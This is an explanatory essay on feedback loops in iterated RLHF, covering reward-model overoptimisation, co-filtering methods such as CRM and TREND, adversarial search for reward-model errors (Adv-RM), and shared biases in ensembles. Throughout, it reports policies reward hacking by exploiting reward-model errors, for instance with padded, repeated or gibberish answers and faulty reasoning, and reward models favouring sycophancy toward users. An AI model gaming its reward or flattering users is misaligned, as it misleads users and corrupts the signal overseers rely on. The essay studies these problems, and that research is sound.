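# Feedback loops between reward models and policies in iterative training

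## How a reward model and a policy train each other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The language model being trained is called the policy. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that stands in for a person's judgement. Developers need the reward model because a single training run can require a hundred thousand scored answers or more, and people cannot score them fast enough. The method first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) recount in *RLHF Deciphered*, and developers later applied it to language models.

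Training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly, and when developers retrain the reward model, they use answers that the policy wrote. An error in either model can therefore pass to the other and back. Researchers study whether such errors shrink or grow over repeated training, and how developers can use differences between models' scores to detect them.

### One round, step by step

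At the start of a round, developers sample two answers from the current policy for each prompt in a set. An annotator picks the better answer, and the two answers plus the choice make up a preference pair. In research simulations, a much larger "gold" reward model often replaces the annotator so that researchers know the true reward, which is what the smaller reward model should measure.

Next comes the reward model. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator picks A is

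P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

With equal scores, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The probability and loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both scores changes neither.

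Then the policy trains against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a restraint the policy could drift towards any text at all that scores well, so developers subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise as

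r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy's probability of producing y, and π_ref is the same probability under a reference policy, usually the model before this training. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy is 2.7 times as likely as the reference to produce an answer, the penalty for that answer is about β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one moves away from the reference.

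Some methods skip a step. In best-of-N, developers sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score to show to a user or use in further training. The conventional formula for how far this moves the output from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 for N = 16. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

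In iterated RLHF, each new round begins with the updated policy generating new answers. These are labeled and used to retrain the reward model, and the policy is then trained further against it.

### Why a fixed reward model stops working

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, but policy training moves the policy away from those answers. As Wolf and colleagues explain, the reward model then has to score text unlike its training data, and a search for high scores will find some answers that are good and others that the reward model has mistakenly scored highly. The result is called overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

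Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a gold reward model as the standard. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in gold score followed R(d) = d(a − c log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the constants a and c depend on the reward model's size and amount of training data. As d grows, the gold score rises and then falls. In their setup, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, which suggests that the penalty slows the policy without correcting the reward model's errors. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a curve of the same form fits DPO-type methods, even though these don't use a separate reward model.

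In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The reward score kept rising, but the policy's score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of training. Opening with "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, but it became a problem as the share of replies that began that way rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

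Collecting more labels at the outset helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The distance a policy can usefully move therefore grows only with that logarithm, by about 2.3 units of KL for each tenfold increase in labels. Their theorem assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without using information about answer quality. Labelling the latest policy's outputs breaks that assumption, because those pairs come from the region where the policy now generates answers and the old reward model is weakest.

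The original case for retraining came from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that Anthropic's reward models became less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a lack of data at those scores. They proposed "iterated online RLHF", which involves collecting new labels and retraining the models roughly every week. Meta also collected labels weekly for its Llama 2 chat models because, according to *Llama 2* (2023), reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the policy's outputs change.

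*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how quickly reward models became less accurate on new data across 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in social chat. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' choice in 72.5% of pairs from its own latest batch, but in only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches, where guessing would get 50%. Each retraining brought accuracy on the newest batch back to between 72% and 74%.

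### Two paths for an error

In one direction, the reward model overrates something and the policy produces more of it. Version 12 of Meta's character model is a clear example. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, while this win rate had typically been between 50% and 65% for successful versions. On internal testers' conversations, the win rate was 43.7%. Depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test, and emoji use had jumped. Nie and colleagues afterwards set 65% as the ceiling for a safe win rate.

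The policy also affects the reward model, through the data it generates. Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, a preference pair carries direct evidence about a trait only if one answer has the trait and the other lacks it. If a trait appears in a share p of answers and the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, 2p(1 − p) of the pairs meet this condition. That is 48% of pairs at p = 60%, but only 2% at p = 99%. A policy that almost always shows a trait therefore yields almost no direct evidence on whether the trait is good, and the retrained reward model may well keep whatever score it gave the trait before. Bai and colleagues worried about this loss of variety, so they showed annotators answers from several snapshots of the policy at once. For *Llama 2*, Meta drew the two answers in each pair from different model variants.

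The policy's outputs also limit which of the reward model's mistakes a developer can find. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of the habits their counselling policy had picked up, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed (78.6% against 78.5%). A new policy trained against it overoptimised again, mostly through different habits.

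### What a small bonus does to a trait

Suppose the reward model gives answers with some trait a bonus of b points over answers that are otherwise alike. This bonus can start very small. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a hypothetical case in which a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than normal to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall preference for that kind of answer rises from 50% to 53%, and collecting more labels doesn't change that. A reward model that fits those labels exactly gives the favoured kind of answer a bonus of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

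For fixed scores, the policy that maximises reward minus KL penalty has an exact form:

π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now divide the total probability of answers with the trait by the total probability of answers without it. Z cancels, and so does everything the two groups have in common, which leaves

new odds of the trait = old odds × exp(b/β)

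If a trait appears in 20% of answers, its odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. When b = β, the odds are multiplied by e, about 2.72, which gives 0.68, or a frequency of about 40%.

The result of the next round depends on the reference policy. If each round continues from the last policy and the penalty measures distance from that policy, the odds grow by another factor of e each round. If each round resets to the original model, the calculation starts again from 20%. The table shows both arrangements over three rounds, with a bonus that stays constant, one that retraining raises, and one that retraining removes.

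| Bonus in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Reference policy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β, β, β | last policy | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| β, β, β | original model | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| β, 2β, 3β | last policy | 20% | 40% | 83% | 99% |
| β, 2β, 3β | original model | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| β, β/2, 0 | last policy | 20% | 40% | 53% | 53% |
| β, β/2, 0 | original model | 20% | 40% | 29% | 20% |

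Resets stop the compounding when the bonus is constant, but not when it rises, because each fresh policy trains against a worse reward model. The trait then climbs just as it did under continuation with a constant bonus. Once retraining has removed the bonus, a reset policy returns to 20%, while a continuing policy stays at 53% until something penalises the trait. Anthropic's 2022 procedure used resets, which Wolf and colleagues found robust but limiting.

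Under a perfect Bradley–Terry fit, the bonus b depends on how often annotators choose the response with the trait in mixed pairs, not on how common the trait is. The bonus grows only if annotators choose that response more often or the new data cause a new kind of error in the reward model.

The formula also describes an ideal policy, and real policies can be far from it. Bai and colleagues set their penalty strength at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. At that strength, the formula predicts that a bonus of 0.12 would multiply the odds by e^120, which is unrealistic; in practice, the length of training determines how far the trait spreads. Answers with and without a trait also usually differ in other ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general rule for any yes-or-no trait, such as agreeing with a user's false belief.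 The rule replaces exp(b/β) with the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the trait, divided by the same average among answers without it. A few answers with extremely high scores can therefore spread the trait even when the typical answer with the trait scores below average.

Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly, with a larger N acting like stronger optimization pressure. If the reward model's bonus for a trait outweighs everything else in the score, the selected response has the trait whenever at least one of the N candidates does. If 20% of the policy's responses have the trait, the selected response has it 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with sixteen.

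### Disagreement, shared error and anchors

Developers have to notice a bonus before they can correct it, and one way to do that is to compare reward models. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model. The two models' scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave the policy's answers a higher average score than the second did. That gap is a disagreement, meaning a difference in how two models score or rank the same answers, and computing it requires no new human labels.

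Bai and colleagues warned that their two models might also fail in the same way. If the annotators behind both halves of the data overrated long answers, both reward models would reward padding equally. The gap between their scores would then be zero, and padding would spread without any warning. Adding a third model trained on the same annotators' labels would not expose this shared error.

An anchor is a source of correction outside the loop, such as new human labels, known answers or a program that checks results. For example, if two reward models both give a high score to an answer that puts 17 × 24 at 418, a calculator will show that the correct product is 408. Baldo and colleagues describe such checkable rewards as now standard for mathematics and code. Counselling and fiction can't be checked this way, so the anchor there is usually more human judgement, which carries any biases the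 annotators have.

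## Two reward models that choose each other's training data

Wrong labels in a reward model's training data can cause overoptimisation. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. To simulate the effect on a policy, they flipped the labels of 30% of the pairs, fitted a reward model to the result, and trained a policy against it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold reward declined late in training, whereas a policy trained from clean labels kept improving.

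If a reward model filters its own data by dropping the pairs on which its loss is high, it removes the evidence against any error it has already learned, because the pairs that contradict the error have high losses. Zhang and colleagues' method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), trains two reward models side by side and uses each model's losses to decide which pairs the other trains on. The dataset is fixed and no policy adds answers to it, so the feedback at this stage runs between the two reward models.

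### One batch, step by step

At the start of each pass through the dataset, one of the models scores every pair. The training program then sorts the pairs from largest to smallest margin, which is the labelled winner's score minus the labelled loser's, so training moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

Both models then compute the Bradley–Terry loss of every pair in a batch. A margin of +2 gives a loss of about 0.13. A margin of −1, where the model scores the labelled loser higher, gives about 1.31. Each model passes on a set share of the batch, the pairs with its lowest losses, and the other model trains on those. Here is an invented batch of five pairs with 80% kept:

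| Pair | Margin and loss, model A | Margin and loss, model B | A trains on it | B trains on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0, 0.13 | +1.5, 0.20 | yes | yes |
| 2 | +1.0, 0.31 | −0.5, 0.97 | no | yes |
| 3 | +0.5, 0.47 | +1.0, 0.31 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.69 | +0.2, 0.60 | yes | yes |
| 5 | −1.0, 1.31 | +0.3, 0.55 | yes | no |

Pair 5 has A's highest loss, so A drops it from the selection for B. If A filtered its own data, it would never train on this pair. But B's loss on the pair is low, so B selects it for A. Training on pair 5 changes A's scores about six times as strongly as training on pair 1, because the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is larger the further a model's prediction is from the label. A disagreement between the models corrects one of them in this way. If both had given pair 5 a margin of −1, both would have dropped it.

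In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept a constant share of the pairs throughout training, although the paper writes this share as λ with a time index, which suggests that it changes. They kept 80% when they flipped no labels or 20% of them, and 70% when they flipped 40%. At the last setting, even a perfect filter would leave errors, because out of 100 pairs with 40 wrong labels it would drop only 30 and leave 10 wrong ones among the remaining 70. To choose the share for a real dataset, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the pairs, which would tie the method to a small set of outside labels.

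The sorting also partly conflicts with keeping a constant share of each batch. If the sort works, wrong labels are concentrated in the last batches of each pass. Suppose 50 of the 64 pairs in a late batch have wrong labels. The filter still keeps 45 pairs, of which at least 31 must be wrong, while in the early batches it discards pairs whose labels are mostly correct. The easy-to-hard order still helps, since accuracy fell by 2.1 to 2.6 points without it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the order keeping the two models at a similar level before the hard and wrong pairs arrive.

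### Gains in accuracy

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues built both reward models on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. They trained them on three datasets: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness; UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers; and Skywork-Reward, a curated set of 80,000 pairs. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, an outside benchmark, for models trained on HH-RLHF. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher.

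| Labels flipped | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | standard | 90.5 | 48.5 | 82.5 | 63.6 | 66.5 |
| 0% | CRM | 90.5 | 48.0 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.6 |
| 20% | standard | 92.3 | 39.0 | 80.3 | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| 20% | CRM | 93.3 | 40.6 | 80.1 | 83.6 | 76.2 |
| 40% | standard | 81.4 | 44.1 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 64.4 |
| 40% | CRM | 85.2 | 34.9 | 68.9 | 86.2 | 74.4 |

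The paper's headline result is a gain of 9.94 points with 40% of labels flipped, but the gain is larger, at 11.1 points, with none flipped. If CRM helped mainly by removing flipped labels, the gain should grow as Zhang and colleagues flip more of them. Errors already in HH-RLHF may partly explain why it doesn't, but there is reason to suspect that dropping high-loss pairs also helps in some other way.

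Most of the improvement is in reasoning. On Chat Hard, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, CRM scored nine points below standard training with 40% of labels flipped. Models trained on UltraFeedback had larger losses on safety, where CRM lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 56.3% with no labels flipped and from 76.5% to 57.3% with 20% flipped. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, CRM gained 4.3 points with no labels flipped but only 1.1 with 40% flipped.

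Zhang and colleagues also compared CRM with three methods that adjust the loss to allow for wrong labels (cDPO, rDPO and ROPO). Averaged over the datasets, CRM reached 76.9%, 74.2% and 68.2% at the three noise levels, against 74.1%, 70.0% and 62.8% for the best alternative at each level. The last comparison, at 40% noise, is a little less reliable because the best alternative there is standard training, and its UltraFeedback result on RewardBench is identical in every category to the HH-RLHF result with no flips, which looks like a copying error.

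The exchange itself seems to improve results, beyond the effect of filtering data or having two models. At 40% flipped labels, a single model that filtered its own data scored 67.6% on RewardBench, about three points above standard training and seven below CRM. With no flipped labels, two independently trained models scored 68.8% when their scores were combined only at test time, while CRM's two models scored 76.4% and 77.6% separately. After training, developers keep whichever model does better on held-out pairs. Policies trained with PPO against the CRM model kept this way gave better answers in dialogue and summarisation, as judged by GPT-4.

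### Two policies that filter each other's pairs

CRM also works with DPO. Two policies train at once, and the margin of a pair comes from the policy's own probabilities:

margin = log [π(winner | x) / π_ref(winner | x)] − log [π(loser | x) / π_ref(loser | x)]

Suppose a policy has become three times as likely as the reference policy to write the labelled winner, and half as likely to write the loser. The margin is log 3 + log 2, or 1.79. DPO multiplies this by β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, and computes a loss of 0.61, slightly below the 0.69 for a policy that still matches the reference. Each policy is then trained on the pairs with the lowest loss under the other policy, to make the winners more likely and the losers less likely.

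In the reward model version, a bad selection distorts a reward model that developers can still test and replace before any policy trains against it. With DPO, a bad selection changes a policy's answers at the next training step, and the changed probabilities then affect the next selection. If both policies have the same bad habit, pairs whose labels penalise it will tend to have high losses, so the filter will tend to drop them.

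The DPO version of CRM had the highest average score when GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with reference answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation at all three noise levels. Counting a tie as half a win, it averaged 76.3%, against 71.6% for rDPO, the next best method. With 40% of labels flipped, its gain over ordinary DPO varied by task. In summarisation, CRM won 43% of comparisons and DPO won 29%. In harmlessness, CRM won more often (71% against 61%) but also lost more often (17% against 9%), so their overall scores were about the same.

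### Three reward models in a ring

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) used a method closely related to CRM to train simulated robot arms to press a button, open a drawer and use a hammer. An annotator compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and three reward models learn from the labels. Model 1 selects pairs for model 2, model 2 for model 3, and model 3 for model 1, each passing on the 60% with the lowest losses. Huang and colleagues gave the models different starting weights and showed them the data in different orders to keep them from converging on the same errors.

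The policy is part of the loop here because the clips come from the robot as it trains. A reward model that has learned from bad labels trains a clumsy robot, whose clips are then less informative to compare. TREND therefore adds one to three expert demonstrations per task, which CRM does not use. The policy imitates these before reinforcement learning starts and keeps training on them afterwards.

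With 40% of the labels flipped, the standard method without a filter failed completely at pressing the button. The ring of three models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. On the hammer task, models that filtered their own data did better than models with no filter but worse than the ring, as in CRM.

Huang and colleagues also found that on the hammer task with 40% flipped labels, about 80% of the selected pairs had correct labels, compared with 60% without filtering and 100% with perfect filtering. This means that out of every 100 pairs, the filter dropped about 28 with wrong labels and 12 with correct ones.

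The experiments also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that can compare images. The wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, not random flips. On the drawer task, 36.4% of the labels were wrong, and TREND still reached about 90% success, against about 40% for the comparison method with one demonstration. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and both methods struggled. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which clip is better, so a low loss can't identify the correct ones.

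### Does a high loss mean a wrong label?

Selection by low loss comes from image classification. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proves that, among examples with the same label, correctly labeled ones have lower losses than incorrectly labeled ones if the model is close enough to an ideal one and the errors meet a certain condition. For preference pairs, the condition on errors is roughly that correct labels outnumber wrong ones in every kind of comparison. If annotators usually prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the correct labels in that kind of comparison are the minority and have high losses.

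Random flips can't produce this situation. If the original labels are right and a researcher flips 40% of them at random, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 60 to 40 everywhere. The tests by Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that right labels are in the majority everywhere, which is what they would need to check. Within those tests, the method does detect errors. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest losses under CRM, 83% had flipped labels, compared with 78% under standard training and 40% for a random choice. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore comes from an ordinary reward model's losses, and the exchange between models adds five percentage points.

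Real errors are less evenly spread. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that they cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that loss-based filters often don't account for this. Their automated error detector flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, while Zhang and colleagues put the figure at 20% to 30%, but neither number establishes how many labels are wrong.

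The most direct test I know of in this literature is by no means favourable to the assumption.

 

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked pairs by the loss of DPO models that had not trained on them, and found that the hardest pairs made the final policy worse. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not improve the policy, as it should have if most of those labels had been wrong. The best share of the data to train on also rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on model size, so at least some of the hard pairs were correctly labeled but too hard for the smaller model.

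Zhang and colleagues also found that, on harmlessness, a policy won 64.3% of comparisons when its reward model had trained only on low-loss pairs, and 40.3% when the reward model had trained on all pairs. They take this as a sign that the full dataset contains noise. The same gap would also appear if the high-loss pairs were correct but too hard for a 3-billion-parameter model to learn from.

Rare but correct judgements are a particular worry because a model has few similar examples to learn them from. In image classification, *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) tested existing detection methods and found them good at removing wrong labels or at keeping hard examples, but not at both. As a partial remedy, *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) proposes giving examples that the filter has seldom selected an extra chance.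 CRM does not do this. Its losses on Chat Hard and safety would be expected if the filter were removing unusual but valid judgements, but this is unproven because Zhang and colleagues did not trace those losses to particular dropped pairs.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues start from the opposite assumption. To build reward models for seven countries, they keep the pairs on which a general reward model contradicts a country's annotators, and treat them as signs of distinctive preferences. Training on those pairs alone lowered average accuracy on each country's full test set to 46.9%, from 62.1% with all the pairs. Their best version reached 63.4%. It also gives less weight to larger disagreements, which they say may be annotator errors, although a score difference can't show whether a disagreement is cultural or a mistake.

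An error that both models share is harder still to correct. In the earlier example, strained annotators raise the preference for some kind of answer from 50% to 53%. Two reward models that fit these labels both give that kind of answer a bonus of 0.12. The loss is then 0.63 on pairs whose labels agree with the bonus and 0.76 on pairs whose labels go against it. The filter drops the pairs with the highest loss, however small the gap. If nothing else separated the pairs, a filter that drops 20 of every 100 would take all 20 from the 47 that go against the bonus. A model fitted to the remaining 53 and 27 would give a bonus of log(53/27), or 0.67, more than five times the original. Real pairs differ in many other ways, so the actual effect would be weaker. Exchanging selections doesn't prevent the bonus from growing, because both models drop the same pairs. The relabelled 5% could reveal the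 error if the new annotators did not share it, but CRM uses those labels only to decide how many pairs to drop.

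## Searching for answers on which reward models disagree

Collaborative Reward Modeling uses only the pairs already in its dataset, so it cannot correct an error that none of those pairs exposes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that searches for such errors. It trains a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The method then adds these answers to the first model's training data as examples of bad ones. No person labels them, so the method depends on the second model's low score being a sound substitute for a human label.

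### How the search works

Call the reward model under attack R₁ and the second one R₂. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both so that their scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prompt x they also compute a threshold T(x), the average score that R₁ gives to answers from the starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adversarial policy begins as a copy of that model and trains by reinforcement learning on this reward:

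R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

The constant C should make the second line always give a lower reward than the first. The appendix lists C as −25, which looks like a sign error, since subtracting −25 would reward the policy for missing the threshold. Because λ is 8, 10 or 12, once an answer passes the threshold, the policy gains far more by lowering R₂ than by raising R₁ further.

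Maximising the gap between the two scores would be a simpler objective, but a policy can do that with good answers that both models score well, one higher than the other. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight in a simulation, the search's success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold it fell to zero, presumably because text that both models score badly then receives a high reward.

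The search keeps an answer only if R₁ scores it above T(x) and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. If R₁ − λR₂ followed a normal distribution, about one ordinary answer in forty would meet the second condition.

Each answer that passes both filters becomes the loser of a new preference pair. The winner is an ordinary answer from the starting policy with an above-average R₁ score. R₁ still scores the loser higher, so every new pair starts with a Bradley–Terry loss above 0.69, and a filter that keeps only low-loss pairs would tend to drop it. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and search the new model for weaknesses. They stop after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeds. The whole procedure takes 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

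### What the search found

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. Four human annotators and two language models served as judges, comparing the adversarial answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial answer higher and the judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model under attack | A weakness the search found | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
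|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% stands out because human annotators rejected most answers of the same kind. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may fool judge models too. The judge and the reward model in that cell both belong to the Llama family, so a shared error is a plausible explanation, though the experiment doesn't test for one.

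On test prompts in the simulation, every selected attack scored above average under R₁ and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average under the gold reward model. An ordinary policy trained for three times the best number of steps produced answers this bad only 1% to 3% of the time. Most of its answers were decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. Because ordinary training seldom produces the failures that the search finds, it isn't obvious that correcting them should help an ordinary policy.

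Adding adversarial pairs to the reward model's training data seems to help, mostly by delaying overoptimisation. In the simulation, policies trained against the corrected reward model reached a slightly higher peak in gold score and lost less of it afterwards. With human preference data, they stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench barely changed (84.0% against 83.3%). Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the adversarial answers. A simpler method that pairs prompts with answers to unrelated prompts was a strong competitor, but its training was less stable.

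The search's failure after two rounds means only that this kind of search no longer works. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training against one type of attack often gives little protection against others, and they note that nobody had tested Adv-RM's models against the standard types. They also found that a model can look more robust than it is when the attacker has too few attempts.

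### Does disagreement mean that the answer is bad?

If one reward model gives an answer 9 out of 10 and another gives it 2, at least one of them is badly wrong, but the gap doesn't show which one. Adv-RM always treats R₂'s score as the correct one. Its objective would reward a good answer that R₂ underrates just as much as a bad answer that R₂ scores correctly, and training R₁ on the underrated answers would introduce new errors.

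Bukharin and colleagues argue that answers with an unusually large gap lie far from the reward models' training data, and are probably poor because they look so unlike the expert answers there. Their main evidence comes from the simulation, where the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among adversarial ones, although R₁ gave both groups similar scores. A large disagreement was therefore a fairly good sign of a bad answer, but a small one gave almost no information about quality. They conclude that penalising disagreement throughout policy training, as some earlier methods do, is not ideal.

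I think the −0.70 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. For a given R₁ score, a larger gap means a lower R₂ score, so the correlation largely measures how well R₂ tracks the gold model on strange text. R₂ was trained on the gold model's labels and may well have learned its mistakes. Those mistakes can be large, since the gold model, Llama-Nemotron 70B, gave high scores to gibberish in the attack experiments.

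The human judgements are better evidence because the annotators had no part in training either model. They preferred the ordinary answer in 79% to 100% of the comparisons, so R₂'s ranking was usually right. At the 79% rate, about a fifth of the new pairs would have had a wrong label or two answers of similar quality. But the annotators judged attacks on the three large published models. The retraining experiments used smaller models, and their 1,000 or so pairs may have been better or worse.

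### Errors that both models make

Suppose R₁ gives two bad answers a score of 9 each, while R₂ gives the first a 2 and the second an 8.8. Adv-RM flags the first answer because its scores differ by 7 points. The second answer's scores differ by only 0.2, so it passes as a good answer.

The objective even pushes the adversarial policy away from the second answer, because it scores a shared error lower than an ordinary answer. With λ = 10, the first answer gets 9 − 20 = −11, the second gets 9 − 88 = −79, and an ordinary answer that both models score 6 gets 6 − 60 = −54.

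Correcting only the first error can also make the second more common. Suppose ordinary answers score 5, the starting policy writes each kind of bad answer 1% of the time, and β = 1. By the formula for the ideal policy given earlier, training against R₁ raises each kind to 26%. If retraining then lowers R₁'s score for the first kind to 2, a new policy almost never writes that kind but writes the second 36% of the time. The correction was still worth making, since the total share of bad answers fell from 53% to 36%, but almost all the remaining bad answers are of the kind that a comparison between R₁ and R₂ misses.

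Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an answer that all the reward models overrate. Earlier work on ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, had shown that this happens in practice. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

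Raw scores from different models aren't comparable, because the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only score differences within a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. The 25 models trained this way had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best answer out of 16 candidates more than half the time.

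When Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a single model's choices beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of an ensemble of five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different runs raised it to 90%. Models from the same run tended to overrate the same answers. The two reward models in Adv-RM's simulation were of this less varied kind, since they shared a base model and differed only in the order of their training data.

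Even the more varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The researchers argue that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a policy moves far from the training data.

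A policy can find such errors without an adversary. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a 2026 experiment in which several models jointly judged a policy's solutions to school math problems. Accuracy rose at first, then declined while the judges' combined reward kept rising. The policy had found forms of faulty reasoning that most judges accepted.

Newer reward models still share biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, four of them at or near the top of the field. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five also tended to side with users. On questions that a model otherwise got right, it preferred the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

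The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers, whereas several newer ones penalised them, which Fein and colleagues link to efforts to remove the original bias. Comparing an old model with a new one could therefore expose a length bias. All five had an overconfidence bias in the same direction, so comparing them would show at most that it is stronger in some than in others. To find these biases, Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers and changed one feature of the response at a time, which gives a standard independent of the reward models. They could reduce the length, hedging and answer-position biases by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations, but this did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users.

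### Would more independent judges help?

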